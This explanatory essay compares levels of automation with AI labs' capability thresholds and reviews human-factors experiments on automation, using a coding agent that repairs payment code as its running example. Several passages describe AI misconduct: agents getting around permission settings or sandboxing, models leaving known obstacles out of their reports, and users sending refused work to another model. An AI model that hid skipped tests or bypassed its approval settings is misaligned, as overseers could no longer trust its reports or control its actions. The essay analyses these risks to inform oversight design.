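OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), classifies both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity, but only Astra as High in self-improvement. Astra is the first model rated High in self-improvement that OpenAI has released outside the company.

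| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 level, editing the code | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1978 level, releasing the fix | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Four stages | As in the third setting | As in the third setting | As in the third setting |
| User role | Approver (4) | Approver (4) | Approver (4) |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity | High | Critical | Critical |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry | High | High | High |
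| OpenAI: self-improvement | Below High | Below High | High |
| Anthropic: automated research | Not crossed | Not crossed | OpenAI's rating doesn't settle it |

In every column, the programmer's formal job is to approve or refuse a request to release the repair, whichever model wrote it. Astra might be more likely to choose the better repair or notice the problem with gift cards. That would improve the request, but the programmer would have the same right to refuse it.

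Astra's status under Anthropic's threshold is uncertain because the two companies' thresholds measure different abilities. A model could help every researcher as much as a skilled assistant would and still be unable to do their work without them.

### What can vary independently

A level of automation belongs to one function in a particular deployment at a particular time. Most capability thresholds apply to a model under a given elicitation. The two ratings therefore depend on different things:

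level = L(function, deployment, time)

status = S(model, elicitation, wording of the threshold)

The first line should include the time because a programmer might approve the first ten commands one by one, get bored, and let the agent make the rest of its edits without asking for approval. The level for editing would then rise from 5 to 7 partway through the job, even though the model hadn't changed.

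A model's threshold classification depends on elicitation because a threshold concerns what the model can do in suitable conditions. OpenAI rated the first Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity based on what it could do "with the right tools and access". The shop may give its agent no security tools and no access to other organizations' systems, but the model stays Critical. The classification also depends on the threshold's wording, so a company can change a model's status by rewriting the threshold.

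A reader cannot work out the levels from the model's status, or the status from the levels. The first table shows four different sets of levels with the same status, and the second shows three different sets of model ratings with the same levels.

Levels and capabilities are independent in the sense that the shop could run any of the three models at any of the four settings, which makes twelve possible versions of the agent. They may still be related in practice. If managers give better models more freedom, the two will tend to rise together, much as Morris and colleagues expect when they write of capability "unlocking" higher levels of autonomy. But that relationship would come from the managers' decisions, and another manager could decide differently.

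### Thresholds that depend on use

The separation is weaker inside an AI company. Suppose the same agent is repairing a failing test in the code that trains the company's next model. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on reliance and access, so the same model might cross it there, especially if it releases changes without review. The threshold's wording doesn't mention approval, so the permission setting matters only if the people judging think it makes sabotage more or less plausible.

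Anthropic's reporting rule for fully autonomous internal research comes closer to specifying a level of automation. Suppose a thousand agents repair training code and run experiments, and each agent must ask an engineer for permission before starting an experiment. If Anthropic removed this requirement, it might have to cover the model in its next Risk Report. If it also determined that the model's risks significantly exceeded those it had already analysed publicly, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days.

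OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement depends on use for a different reason. It refers to a model's impact on OpenAI's own researchers, and a model allowed only to suggest code would probably help them less than one allowed to run experiments overnight. OpenAI's internal permission settings, unlike the shop's, could therefore affect whether its model meets the threshold, or at least when the company finds out.

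The safeguards a threshold requires can also depend on how the model is used. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself when the company deploys it internally on a large scale.

In all these exceptions, the way people use a model affects its status or the duties that follow, not the reverse. Most concern AI companies' own use of models. A shop that switches its agent from asking first to reporting afterwards will almost never change the model's status, but an AI company that makes the same switch across its research staff might.

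### When the model limits the level

Limited capability can rule out a high level of automation. If a model can't operate the shop's release tool, a person still has to release the fix, even if the model has permission to do it. More often, the model can do the job but makes too many mistakes to be left unsupervised.

Some invented figures show how this limit works. Suppose a review costs $50 of the programmer's time, a bad release costs $5,000, and the programmer catches nine bad repairs out of ten. If the agent gets a share e of its repairs wrong, the expected cost per repair is:

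without review: 5,000e

with review: 50 + 500e

The two costs are equal when e is about 1.1%, or one bad repair in ninety. An agent that gets 10% of its repairs wrong costs $500 per repair without review and $100 with it, so the shop should keep the review. At an error rate of 0.5%, the cost is $25 without review and $52.50 with it, so the shop would save money by letting the agent release its own work.

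The answer also depends on how well the programmer reviews repairs. If the programmer catches only half the bad ones, the break-even error rate rises to 2%. The case for letting the agent release repairs alone then looks stronger, even though the agent is no better and the shop's only check is worse. A manager in this position might do better to improve the review.

Capability therefore limits which levels are sensible, but it doesn't determine the level. An agent with a 10% error rate would still be at level 7 if a careless manager let it release everything. A threshold rating would not give the missing error rate either. Sol's Critical rating concerns finding and exploiting security flaws, and a model that excels at that can still misjudge what should happen when a customer buys two gift cards.

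High capability can also make a low level of automation less reliable as a limit on the agent. A permission setting is software, and it holds only if the agent can't get around it or doesn't try. OpenAI's 2025 framework warns that models that can act for long periods without direction and can bypass sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. If the shop's agent could release a fix without the required approval, level 5 would describe the intended design but not the agent's actual authority.

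Smaller differences between models also affect how much control the programmer has. According to OpenAI, if a user doesn't answer a question, GPT-6 Astra continues on reasonable assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on important decisions. Under the third setting, the model has to judge whether the choice between the two repairs is important enough to wait. The company adds that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier limits. If a programmer said "don't touch the refund code" and later asked for a clearer error message, an older model might stop following the first instruction.

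Level 7 also depends on the model's honesty, since the computer must always tell the person what it did. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Suppose the agent couldn't run the test for refunds, released the fix anyway and didn't mention the skipped test in its summary. The agent would be classified at level 7 but would behave more like level 9, at which the computer decides what the person should know.

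Given these cases, the statement about levels needs a qualification. Replacing the model in a deployment can change the level in practice when the permission setting leaves something to the model's judgement. A level still can't be computed from a capability threshold, because no threshold in the table rates how often a model asks questions or leaves things out of its reports.

### Who decides, vetoes, stops and answers

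The operator here is the programmer. The 1978 level specifies whether the programmer can refuse the release, but level 7 does not specify whether anyone can interrupt the agent. The user roles are clearer about interruption, since even an observer has an off switch.

Neither scale measures how useful the programmer's veto is. A request to release a fix with the note "all tests pass" would look the same for either repair, so to use the veto well, the programmer would have to know that the agent had chosen between two repairs.

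The capability thresholds give the programmer no authority over the release, but they can lead the AI company to set its own limits. After finding that both GPT-6.2 models were worse than before at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. If part of the payment repair looked like an attack on a payment system, the agent might refuse to write it. In that case, the shop's programmer and manager could not authorise the work even if they both wanted it done.

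The level mainly helps the manager assign authority. The third setting requires someone to approve releases, and the manager can decide who. The fourth requires a plan for what happens after the agent is stopped, because stopping it doesn't undo its work. OpenAI can halt model output in its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the shop could stop its agent that quickly and took two payments a second, it would take 70 payments before the agent stopped. It would also keep running the faulty code until someone restored the old version.

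A threshold rating can also help the same manager decide how much access to give the agent. If the model is rated Critical in cybersecurity, the manager has reason to limit the agent's passwords and network connections to what the repair needs, even under a setting that requires approval for everything. The rating is not evidence that the agent is good at payments.

Managers at AI companies get much more from the thresholds, because the frameworks name who decides about the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Thresholds rarely limit what a particular person may do, but Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies restrict the ability of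 every employee, including the chief executive, to get around internal rules on using the models.

Which scheme is more useful to a regulator depends on what it regulates. Suppose the fix is faulty and the shop overcharges 10,000 customers by $40 each, or $400,000 in total. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The shop's mistake is at most one 250,000th of that financial figure. A consumer regulator would learn nothing about the mistake from the framework's thresholds, but could use the level of automation to establish whether anyone had a chance to refuse the release.

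A regulator of AI companies would get more from the thresholds, because it can learn from them what a company believes its model can do and what safeguards should follow. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic handles legal requirements that differ from its policy in separate documents. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good.

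EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes a 2018 paper in which Kaber lists criticisms of levels of automation, including that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". The safety frameworks also don't identify who is responsible for outcomes such as the overcharging, at least when they result from a lab customer's ordinary use of a model. They make certain executives responsible for decisions about the model and leave decisions about the shop's releases to the shop.

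It would be natural to blame a programmer who approved the agent's request, though this is fairer if the request described both repairs than if it reported only that the tests had passed. If the agent released the fix by itself, the programmer had nothing to approve, and whoever chose that setting has more to explain. Neither the level of automation nor the autonomy threshold records who chose it.

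## Why ordered levels and thresholds fit general-purpose agents badly

The shop's coding agent needed two level numbers, because it could edit freely but had to ask before releasing anything. Military drones had raised the same difficulty years earlier, and this was one reason a panel of US defence advisers recommended in 2012 that the Pentagon stop using levels.

### The Pentagon's advisers

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, wrote *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had paid for, and judged them "not particularly helpful" to designers. This criticism did not come from distrust of machines, since the report also argues that the armed forces were making too little use of autonomy in unmanned vehicles.

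According to the task force, Sheridan's levels were a way to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. The armed services had turned them into development plans, in which engineers added functions to move a vehicle up to the next level. But a drone may hold its course by itself while a person decides what to photograph, which puts it at two levels at once, and the division of work may change again when it lands.

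The task force also thought that these plans drew attention to the computer and away from the people using it. Engineers built functions to reach a level and neglected the displays that would have let operators confirm what the vehicle was doing. The task force blamed this for brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed. Its evidence on staffing is weaker. It reports that a single combat air patrol often needed 170 people, but also that demand had grown from an expected 20 drone orbits to 85 around the clock, which would have strained the fleet even if its designers had not used levels.

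Instead of levels, the task force offered a framework with three views of a system. A designer considers who uses the autonomy (the vehicle's operator, a team leader or the mission commander), how the division of work changes over the mission, and five trade-offs. For example, a route planner that finds the best route in expected conditions may cope badly with surprises, and a system that follows its plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense. The framework gives designers questions to answer, but they can't use it to rank one drone as more autonomous than another.

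### Starting from dependence

Levels also tend to define the person's job as whatever the machine can't do, which Canellas and Haga (2020) call "leftover allocation" in *Unsafe At Any Level*. They compare the driver of a level 2 car to a person sharing an assignment with a partner, where only the partner has seen the instructions. The partner may become unable to continue without warning, and the first person must then finish the assignment immediately and is entirely at fault if the pair fails.

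Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who study teams of people and robots, argue that design should start from interdependence, the ways each party needs or could use the other's help. In their method, coactive design, the designer breaks the work into tasks, records what each party can contribute to them, and builds in whatever the two need to support each other. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, describes this as a way to work out what designers "should" automate.

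In the payment repair, only the programmer knows whether customers should be able to buy two identical gift cards, but the programmer doesn't know that the agent has run into this question. A designer who only set the agent to level 5 would miss this, but one who analyzed how the agent and programmer depend on each other would find it and make the agent ask.

However, Kaber notes that the analysis requires data on what each party can do and on the planned workflow. A general-purpose agent has no planned workflow, so a designer could carry out the analysis for payment repairs but not for everything that users might request. The questions that Johnson and his colleagues ask about any joint work still apply to these agents. They ask whether each party can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy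 Osmani suggests a similar test for coding agents, based on how quickly people would find out that the agent was wrong, how cleanly they could undo its work, and what would prove that it was right.

### More automation without less control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a single list running from human control to automation implies that people must give up control whenever the machine does more. He puts human control and automation on separate axes instead.

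| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | The goal for complex, poorly understood tasks |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

A surgical robot, for example, can give a surgeon finer control over cuts in hard-to-reach places. Shneiderman does not recommend high automation and high control for everything. An airbag has to act before a person could, and people play the piano partly for the satisfaction of mastering it. He also warns against too much human control, and approves of interlocks such as the one that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

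The surgical robot shows that a machine can do more while a person controls more, but they do different things. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the robot makes the movement precise. For any single decision the trade-off remains, because if the surgeon and the robot disagreed about where to cut, one would have to prevail. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues can already represent this robot, with a low level of automation for choosing an action and a high level for carrying it out. Shneiderman accepts that the stages are a refinement but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. Some people have read the scales that way, but that message is harder to find in the 2000 paper, which recommends a low level of automation for risky choices.

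His second axis is most useful for distinguishing between systems at the same level. The shop could leave its agent at level 7, where it releases repairs and reports afterwards, and give the programmer a button that restores the old version within seconds. This would give the programmer much more control without changing the level.

Shneiderman and Johnson's group agree that levels are a poor guide to design but disagree about what should replace them. Johnson's group treats the machine as a partner in joint activity. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and that people should see themselves as operating them, partly because this makes it clear who is responsible. An agent that asks questions and proposes plans looks more like a partner. But if it charges a shop's customers twice, the shop can't discipline it or recover the money from it, so Shneiderman's view seems safer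 on responsibility.

### Whether to repair levels or drop them

David Kaber, who wrote the ten-level taxonomy of 1999 with Endsley, opened a debate about levels in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. He accepted many of the criticisms but wanted to keep the levels and add detailed descriptions of how people respond to each. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he defended levels partly on practical grounds, arguing that they are "handy" and that researchers should be reluctant to discard them before having something better to offer designers.

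Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory that fails. Part of their case is about whether levels predict how operators perform, which experiments can test. The rest is conceptual, since they suspect that the categories themselves are faulty, in which case describing each level in more detail would not help.

Jamieson and Skraaning cite several airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots can turn on features such as the autopilot and the automatic throttle independently, so the combinations don't fall into a clear order. Three such features give eight combinations, and it isn't obvious whether the autopilot alone is a higher level than the automatic throttle alone. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone was finding the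 levels useful, and nobody was. One workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines had tried levels in daily operation and dropped them for a specific reason.

Defenders of the levels mostly responded by claiming less for them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that a model based on the degree of automation can meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify it in some respects and elaborate it in others. That partly answers the airlines, because a combination of features can have a degree of automation without matching one level in a fixed order, although some combinations would still be hard to compare. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, presents a grid in which a designer chooses a level for each function and decides when that level applies. In her model, the level is one of several design choices, which also include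 the interface.

Kaber also summarizes other views. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does each task but not who is able to do it, which matters when somebody has to take over. Christopher Miller thought that dividing automation into levels could reveal some causes of good and bad performance, but that this left out how the person and the machine negotiate over a task. Mary Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

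By 2019 Kaber was proposing that designers use levels for a first sketch of who might do what, then turn to methods such as coactive design to work out the details and test prototypes. This is a sensible compromise, but a large retreat from the idea that a designer could predict how people would perform from a level of automation.

The debate also raised two questions on which Jamieson and Skraaning had found no useful guidance in the research on levels. While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, they had needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should handle the interaction. Anyone who runs a dozen coding agents now faces the first question.

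### Levels applied to agents

A designer who assigns levels starts with a list of functions. An agent investigating the shop's double charge might read the code, look up the payment company's documentation, and write a program that replays last week's payment requests. Nobody would have listed the replay beforehand, and it is the most dangerous of the three actions if the requests reach real cards.

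The designer can still assign levels to kinds of action, for example by allowing the agent to read anything but requiring approval before it contacts the payment system. This works if each tool does one narrow thing, but a tool that runs arbitrary code can both read files and contact the payment system, so it may be better to restrict where the agent works. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the tool and on how hard the action is to reverse in practice, not on who approved it. If the shop gives the agent a copy of the payment system with no real cards in it, the agent can replay anything there at level 7, and the programmer's approval matters only when something leaves the copy.

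Levels also change during a session. Osmani writes that engineers commonly move between several levels of autonomy in a day, sometimes within one task. An average level would be misleading because the numbers on an ordered scale are only ranks. If half of an agent's actions are at level 5, where a person approves them, and half are at level 7, where the agent reports afterwards, the average is level 6, where the person has a limited time to veto, even though none of the actions were handled that way. A count of the actions at each level would be accurate, but nobody could compile it until the session was over.

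Human factors researchers can fairly say that they studied shifts in authority, under the name of adaptive automation, long before there were coding agents, and that the levels always described particular moments. But Sheridan and Verplank's list doesn't specify who may order a shift. Mirsky's scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* does. At level 3 the agent may hand back control, while at level 4 it keeps control unless a person overrides it. Usage records can show how often agents hand back control and how often people override them.

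Levels are harder to assign when the approver can be another agent. Osmani describes Codex's Auto-review feature, in which a separate reviewer agent makes some of the final approvals. The agent that writes the code is then at level 5 with respect to its reviewer, while the pair may be at level 7 with respect to the programmer. Osmani thinks a single ladder can't represent this kind of work and uses two axes, one for how far each agent goes by itself and one for how many agents are running and who coordinates them.

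A single level for the whole group, based only on its dealings with people, would settle who has authority but hide how good the internal check is. A defender of levels could reply that an autopilot also contains parts that check one another, and nobody gives each part a level. But suppose two groups at level 7 each produce 50 bad repairs in every 1,000. In one, the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, so it might miss a tenth of the bad repairs and let 5 reach customers. In the other, the reviewer runs on the same model as the writer, so it might share the writer's blind spots, miss 60% and let 30 through.

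The number of approvals is another problem. If a programmer runs 20 agents and each asks for approval 12 times an hour, the programmer gets 240 requests an hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, the programmer can check only 30 of them, or one in eight. The design is still at level 5, and the programmer still has the right to refuse every request. Osmani calls the usual result "approval fatigue", in which every request starts to feel the same, and says that tired users commonly go on to give their agents far wider access than the work needs.

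This objection applies more to the level number than to the method behind it. A design that produced 240 requests an hour would fail the workload check that Parasuraman and colleagues recommend. But a designer makes that check only once. A coding agent that passed it with one session open may fail when the user opens nineteen more, and by then the designer is no longer involved. A company could limit how many agents each person runs, or require approval only for actions that would be hard to undo.

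Levels 7 to 9 of the list assume that the designer decides what the computer reports. That is reasonable for an alarm that sounds when a reading passes a set value. But a general-purpose agent writes its own account of its work, and that account can mislead without containing a false statement. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave*, recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which can't detect whether their model of the world matches the actual world. For example, an agent that tested its repair on an outdated copy of the shop's database might mislead by correctly reporting that all the tests had passed.

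The designer can regain control of the reporting by having ordinary software, which the agent can't alter, record every command and test result. Osmani recommends reviewing such evidence, including the changed code, the logs and any known gaps, and warns against letting the agent's summary replace it. This record lets the system meet the definition of level 7 whatever the agent writes. But the record of a long job may run to thousands of lines, and a programmer with no time to read it will probably ask another agent for a summary.

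Someone who would never use a level to design an agent might still want one to describe it to others. A customer can remember "It asks before it spends money", even though that leaves out most of what the agent does. According to Canellas and Haga, the SAE standard describes its levels as a classification that is meant to "facilitate clear communications" and "imposes no requirements". Liu and colleagues cite those levels as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

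Canellas and Haga warned in 2020 that many US states allowed driving automation without formal regulation only up to level 2, so a number meant for communication had helped determine which cars the authorities examined. A similar law for agents would give developers a reason to add approval buttons that users click without reading, because each button would lower the agent's official level.

### Thresholds applied to agents

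The Defense Science Board complained that levels imply discrete steps of machine intelligence. Capability thresholds seem open to the same complaint, since models often improve gradually and a threshold marks a single point. But a company needs a cutoff, because many safeguards are either in place or not. It can use a threshold to decide when to add them without describing everything the model can do. A more serious problem for general-purpose agents is that most thresholds describe the model and leave out much of what makes a particular agent dangerous.

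One thing that ordered levels and thresholds omit is an agent's access to tools and systems. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* rates an agent's operational reach on a five-level scale, separate from the scale for how people oversee it. Adding one tool, such as one for making bank transfers, could immediately move an agent up the scale of reach without any new test by the model's developer.

The best defense of thresholds is that a developer can't know which tools its customers will connect. It can test the model with good tools and plenty of effort, estimate the worst any customer could do with it, and choose safeguards for that case. This is the right approach for a company that sells one model to thousands of customers. But the estimate will be too low if a customer has something the testers lacked, such as passwords to the control system of a working factory. Capability and access may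 also grow together. Woods expects people to delegate more authority to more capable software, and warns that the more capable the software is, the larger the consequences when it misbehaves.

A weak model can do damage too. A small firm might let a cheap model pay its invoices from the company account. If a thief posing as a supplier emails new bank details, the model could send the thief $80,000. This mistake requires no skill in biology, hacking or AI research, so the model could be below every threshold in every framework. A more capable model might notice the forgery.

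The companies could answer that they wrote their frameworks for catastrophes, and that banks, employers and courts already deal with misdirected payments. If the thresholds covered every expensive mistake, almost every model would exceed them, and the thresholds would no longer help a company decide which models need extraordinary protection. This defence is persuasive, but it also means that a manager shouldn't assume that a model with a low rating can safely use the company account unsupervised.

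Zheng and colleagues' permission procedure suits the invoice agent better. A reviewer first rates the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could have, and then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, the reviewer moves down a level and asks again. At level 4 the agent would pursue a goal without approval for each step. At level 3 a person would approve its actions, unless the firm could reverse them or had some other way to limit the harm. At level 1 the agent would do single tasks only when a person called on it. If even that were too risky, the firm would have to redesign the application. Since a bank transfer is hard to recover, the reviewer would probably stop at level 3, with a person approving each payment.

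The procedure depends on someone judging correctly what risk is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues use their company's existing risk questionnaires for this, and advise organisations without such a process to set one up. A small firm may not have one, and it is also the sort of firm that might give a cheap model control of its bank account.

Thresholds may also miss what several agents can do together. Suppose a harmful job has 40 steps, and a model completes each step correctly 95% of the time. If one mistake ruins the job, a single agent finishes it with probability:

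0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

Now add a second copy of the model that checks each step. It catches 80% of the mistakes, never rejects good work, and sends each mistake it catches back for one more try. The chance of getting a step right rises to 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988, and the chance of finishing becomes:

0.988⁴⁰ ≈ 0.62

A tester who ran the model alone would see it fail about seven times in eight, while a customer who arranged two copies of the same model in this way would succeed more often than not. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that a system of interacting agents can behave autonomously in ways that no single component explains.

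Testers can meet much of this objection by running groups of agents during elicitation. The wording of some thresholds already covers groups. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether the company's "models", in the plural, could replace its research staff, and a doubling in the pace of progress would count however many agents produced it. The objection applies more to thresholds that describe an ability, because the result depends on which arrangements of agents the testers thought to try.

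Customers can also combine models from different companies. One company's model might plan a job, another's might write the code, and a third, open-weight model might do the parts that the first two refuse. Each developer could test its own model thoroughly and correctly find it below the threshold. The present frameworks don't require any developer to test the combination.

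## Experiments on how people perform at different levels of automation

Since about 1990, researchers have run experiments on whether people perform better or worse at higher levels of automation, mostly with students doing simulated tasks. This is easier to test than whether the levels make sense as categories, which is what much of the argument over them is about.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who had studied people running industrial processes, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the tasks they can't automate and the exhausting work of monitoring the machine. The operator stops practising the job but must step in at the rare moments when practice matters most. Operators of a highly automated plant may therefore need more training than those who run it by hand.

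Later researchers extended her argument to degrees of automation, predicting that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them less aware of the situation and worse at coping when it fails. Wickens and his collaborators call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works but set them back further when it fails.

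In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes a related problem that she calls the automation conundrum, in which people monitor automation less closely as it becomes more reliable and are less likely to be able to take over.

Experimenters usually compare at least two degrees of automation and measure some combination of routine performance, failure performance, workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on, what it implies and what will probably happen next). It matters a good deal whether the automation stops, leaving the person to do the job by hand, or carries on and gets the job wrong. Most of the older evidence on failure performance comes from automation that stopped. By contrast, when a coding agent delivers a faulty repair and reports success, the programmer first has to notice that something is wrong.

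### Endsley's experiments

Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules in place of a human expert's judgement. They compared five levels, from unaided work to full automation, and then made the expert system fail. After the failure, lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. Operators who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought operators most likely lost awareness because they went from working the problem out to passively receiving the answer. A laboratory session is too short for skills to fade much, so the experiment could not test the part of Bainbridge's argument about lost practice.

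Endsley and Kaber then tested all ten levels of their taxonomy on thirty university students. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes what is apparently the same experiment they published in full in 1999. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds toward the centre of a screen. Students earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for letting them reach a deadline. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

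Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times for a minute each, and the student had to work by hand. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about what was happening.

| Measure | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 1, and levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 |
| Boxes missed | Fewest at levels 7 and 8 | Most at level 1 |
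| Recovery after the automation cut out | Levels where the student helped carry out the actions | Levels 3 and 8 |
| Understanding of the situation | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 | All other levels |

Level 8 fits the lumberjack effect, since students missed few boxes there but recovered badly from the failure. Recovery was just as much of a problem at level 3, which doesn't fit the effect because level 3 is near the bottom of the scale. At both levels, students could queue up boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think students who were planning ahead paid less attention to what was happening at that moment, including the failure.

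The awareness results contradict the prediction. Students understood the situation better when the computer chose the strategy or shared in choosing it, which it does mostly at the upper levels. They had less to do and so presumably had more time to look at the screen. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* also reports that workload was lower when the computer chose.

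Students did worse when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. This counts against the idea that the middle of a scale, where people and machines work most closely together, must be best. But thirty students is a small sample for comparing ten levels, and a game with boxes may reward quick decisions more than most jobs do.

### Combining eighteen experiments

Results varied from one experiment to another. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined eighteen experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onward and asked colleagues for reports that were hard to find. They included only experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation and measured at least one relevant outcome.

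They then ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation. Higher levels and later stages both counted as more automation, and manual work counted as zero. This method can't rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a later one, but none of the eighteen experiments included that comparison.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and her co-authors ranked the outcomes too. If two conditions differed significantly, they got different ranks, and otherwise they tied. Kendall's tau then measures how closely the two rankings agree:

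τ = (C − D) / √(P × (P − T))

Here P is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number in which the more automated condition had the higher outcome, D is the number in which it had the lower outcome, and T is the number that tied. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and performance is better only at the highest. Of the three pairs, two have better performance in the more automated condition and one is a tie, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. τ would be the same whether the improvement was barely significant or enormous.

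| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine performance is the firmest result. Twelve of the sixteen experiments found it, three found no effect and one found the reverse. The harm after a breakdown is less certain, with five of nine experiments pointing that way. The p-value for this harm, 0.03, comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double it to 0.06, just over the usual cutoff of 0.05. The workload trend did not meet the meta-analysis's own cutoff, and the meta-analysis urges caution about its awareness results.

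One entry in the meta-analysis also looks wrong. It records workload as rising steeply with automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment (+0.80), but their abstract reports lower workload when the computer selected the options. If the entry has the wrong sign, correcting it would move the average from −0.24 to about −0.38, so the evidence that automation reduces workload may be stronger than the meta-analysis suggests.

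The individual values also show how finely experiments can separate levels. Endsley and Kiris's experiment got −0.84 for performance after the failure. With five levels there are ten pairs, and only one pattern of results gives that value, in which seven pairs go against more automation and three are ties:

−7/√(10 × 7) = −0.84

Three of the five levels were therefore statistically indistinguishable. For Endsley and Kaber's ten levels, the corresponding value is +0.03, so the level had practically no relationship to how well students coped with a breakdown.

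### The boundary between analysing and choosing

After seeing the overall results, Onnasch and her co-authors looked for reasons why some experiments showed the trade-off and others didn't. It seemed to matter whether an experiment compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action. Participants' expertise, the number of tasks they had to do at once and the quality of the displays made no apparent difference.

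In six experiments, automation went from giving people information to recommending or choosing actions. In these experiments, the level of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. One proposed explanation is that people keep better track of a situation when they choose the actions themselves, much as they remember a word better if they came up with it. If so, having an air traffic aid recommend manoeuvres as well as flag converging aircraft would be riskier than any improvement in the flagging.

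The −0.90 is much less solid than it looks, because the meta-analysis's table shows that only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1. Teams that included Onnasch and Manzey ran both. In one, only the most highly automated aid, which also carried out the actions, seems to have caused trouble when people had to return to manual work, so the critical step may have been from choosing actions to carrying them out. Two experiments can't establish where in the sequence the harm begins, but the boundary is plausible and deserves its own experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues also had good reasons that don't depend on it for recommending a low level of automation for risky choices.

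In the same experiment, people's tendency to trust the aid too much and follow its wrong advice did not depend on the degree of automation. This finding is more relevant to AI agents. If it holds generally, lowering an agent's level of automation would help people take over when the agent stops, but would do less to help them notice when it is wrong.

Onnasch and her co-authors also rejected the simple advice that medium automation is best because, on their reading, each increase in automation improves routine performance but adds some risk after a failure. A designer who is seriously worried about whether people can take over when automation fails should keep them involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

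### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

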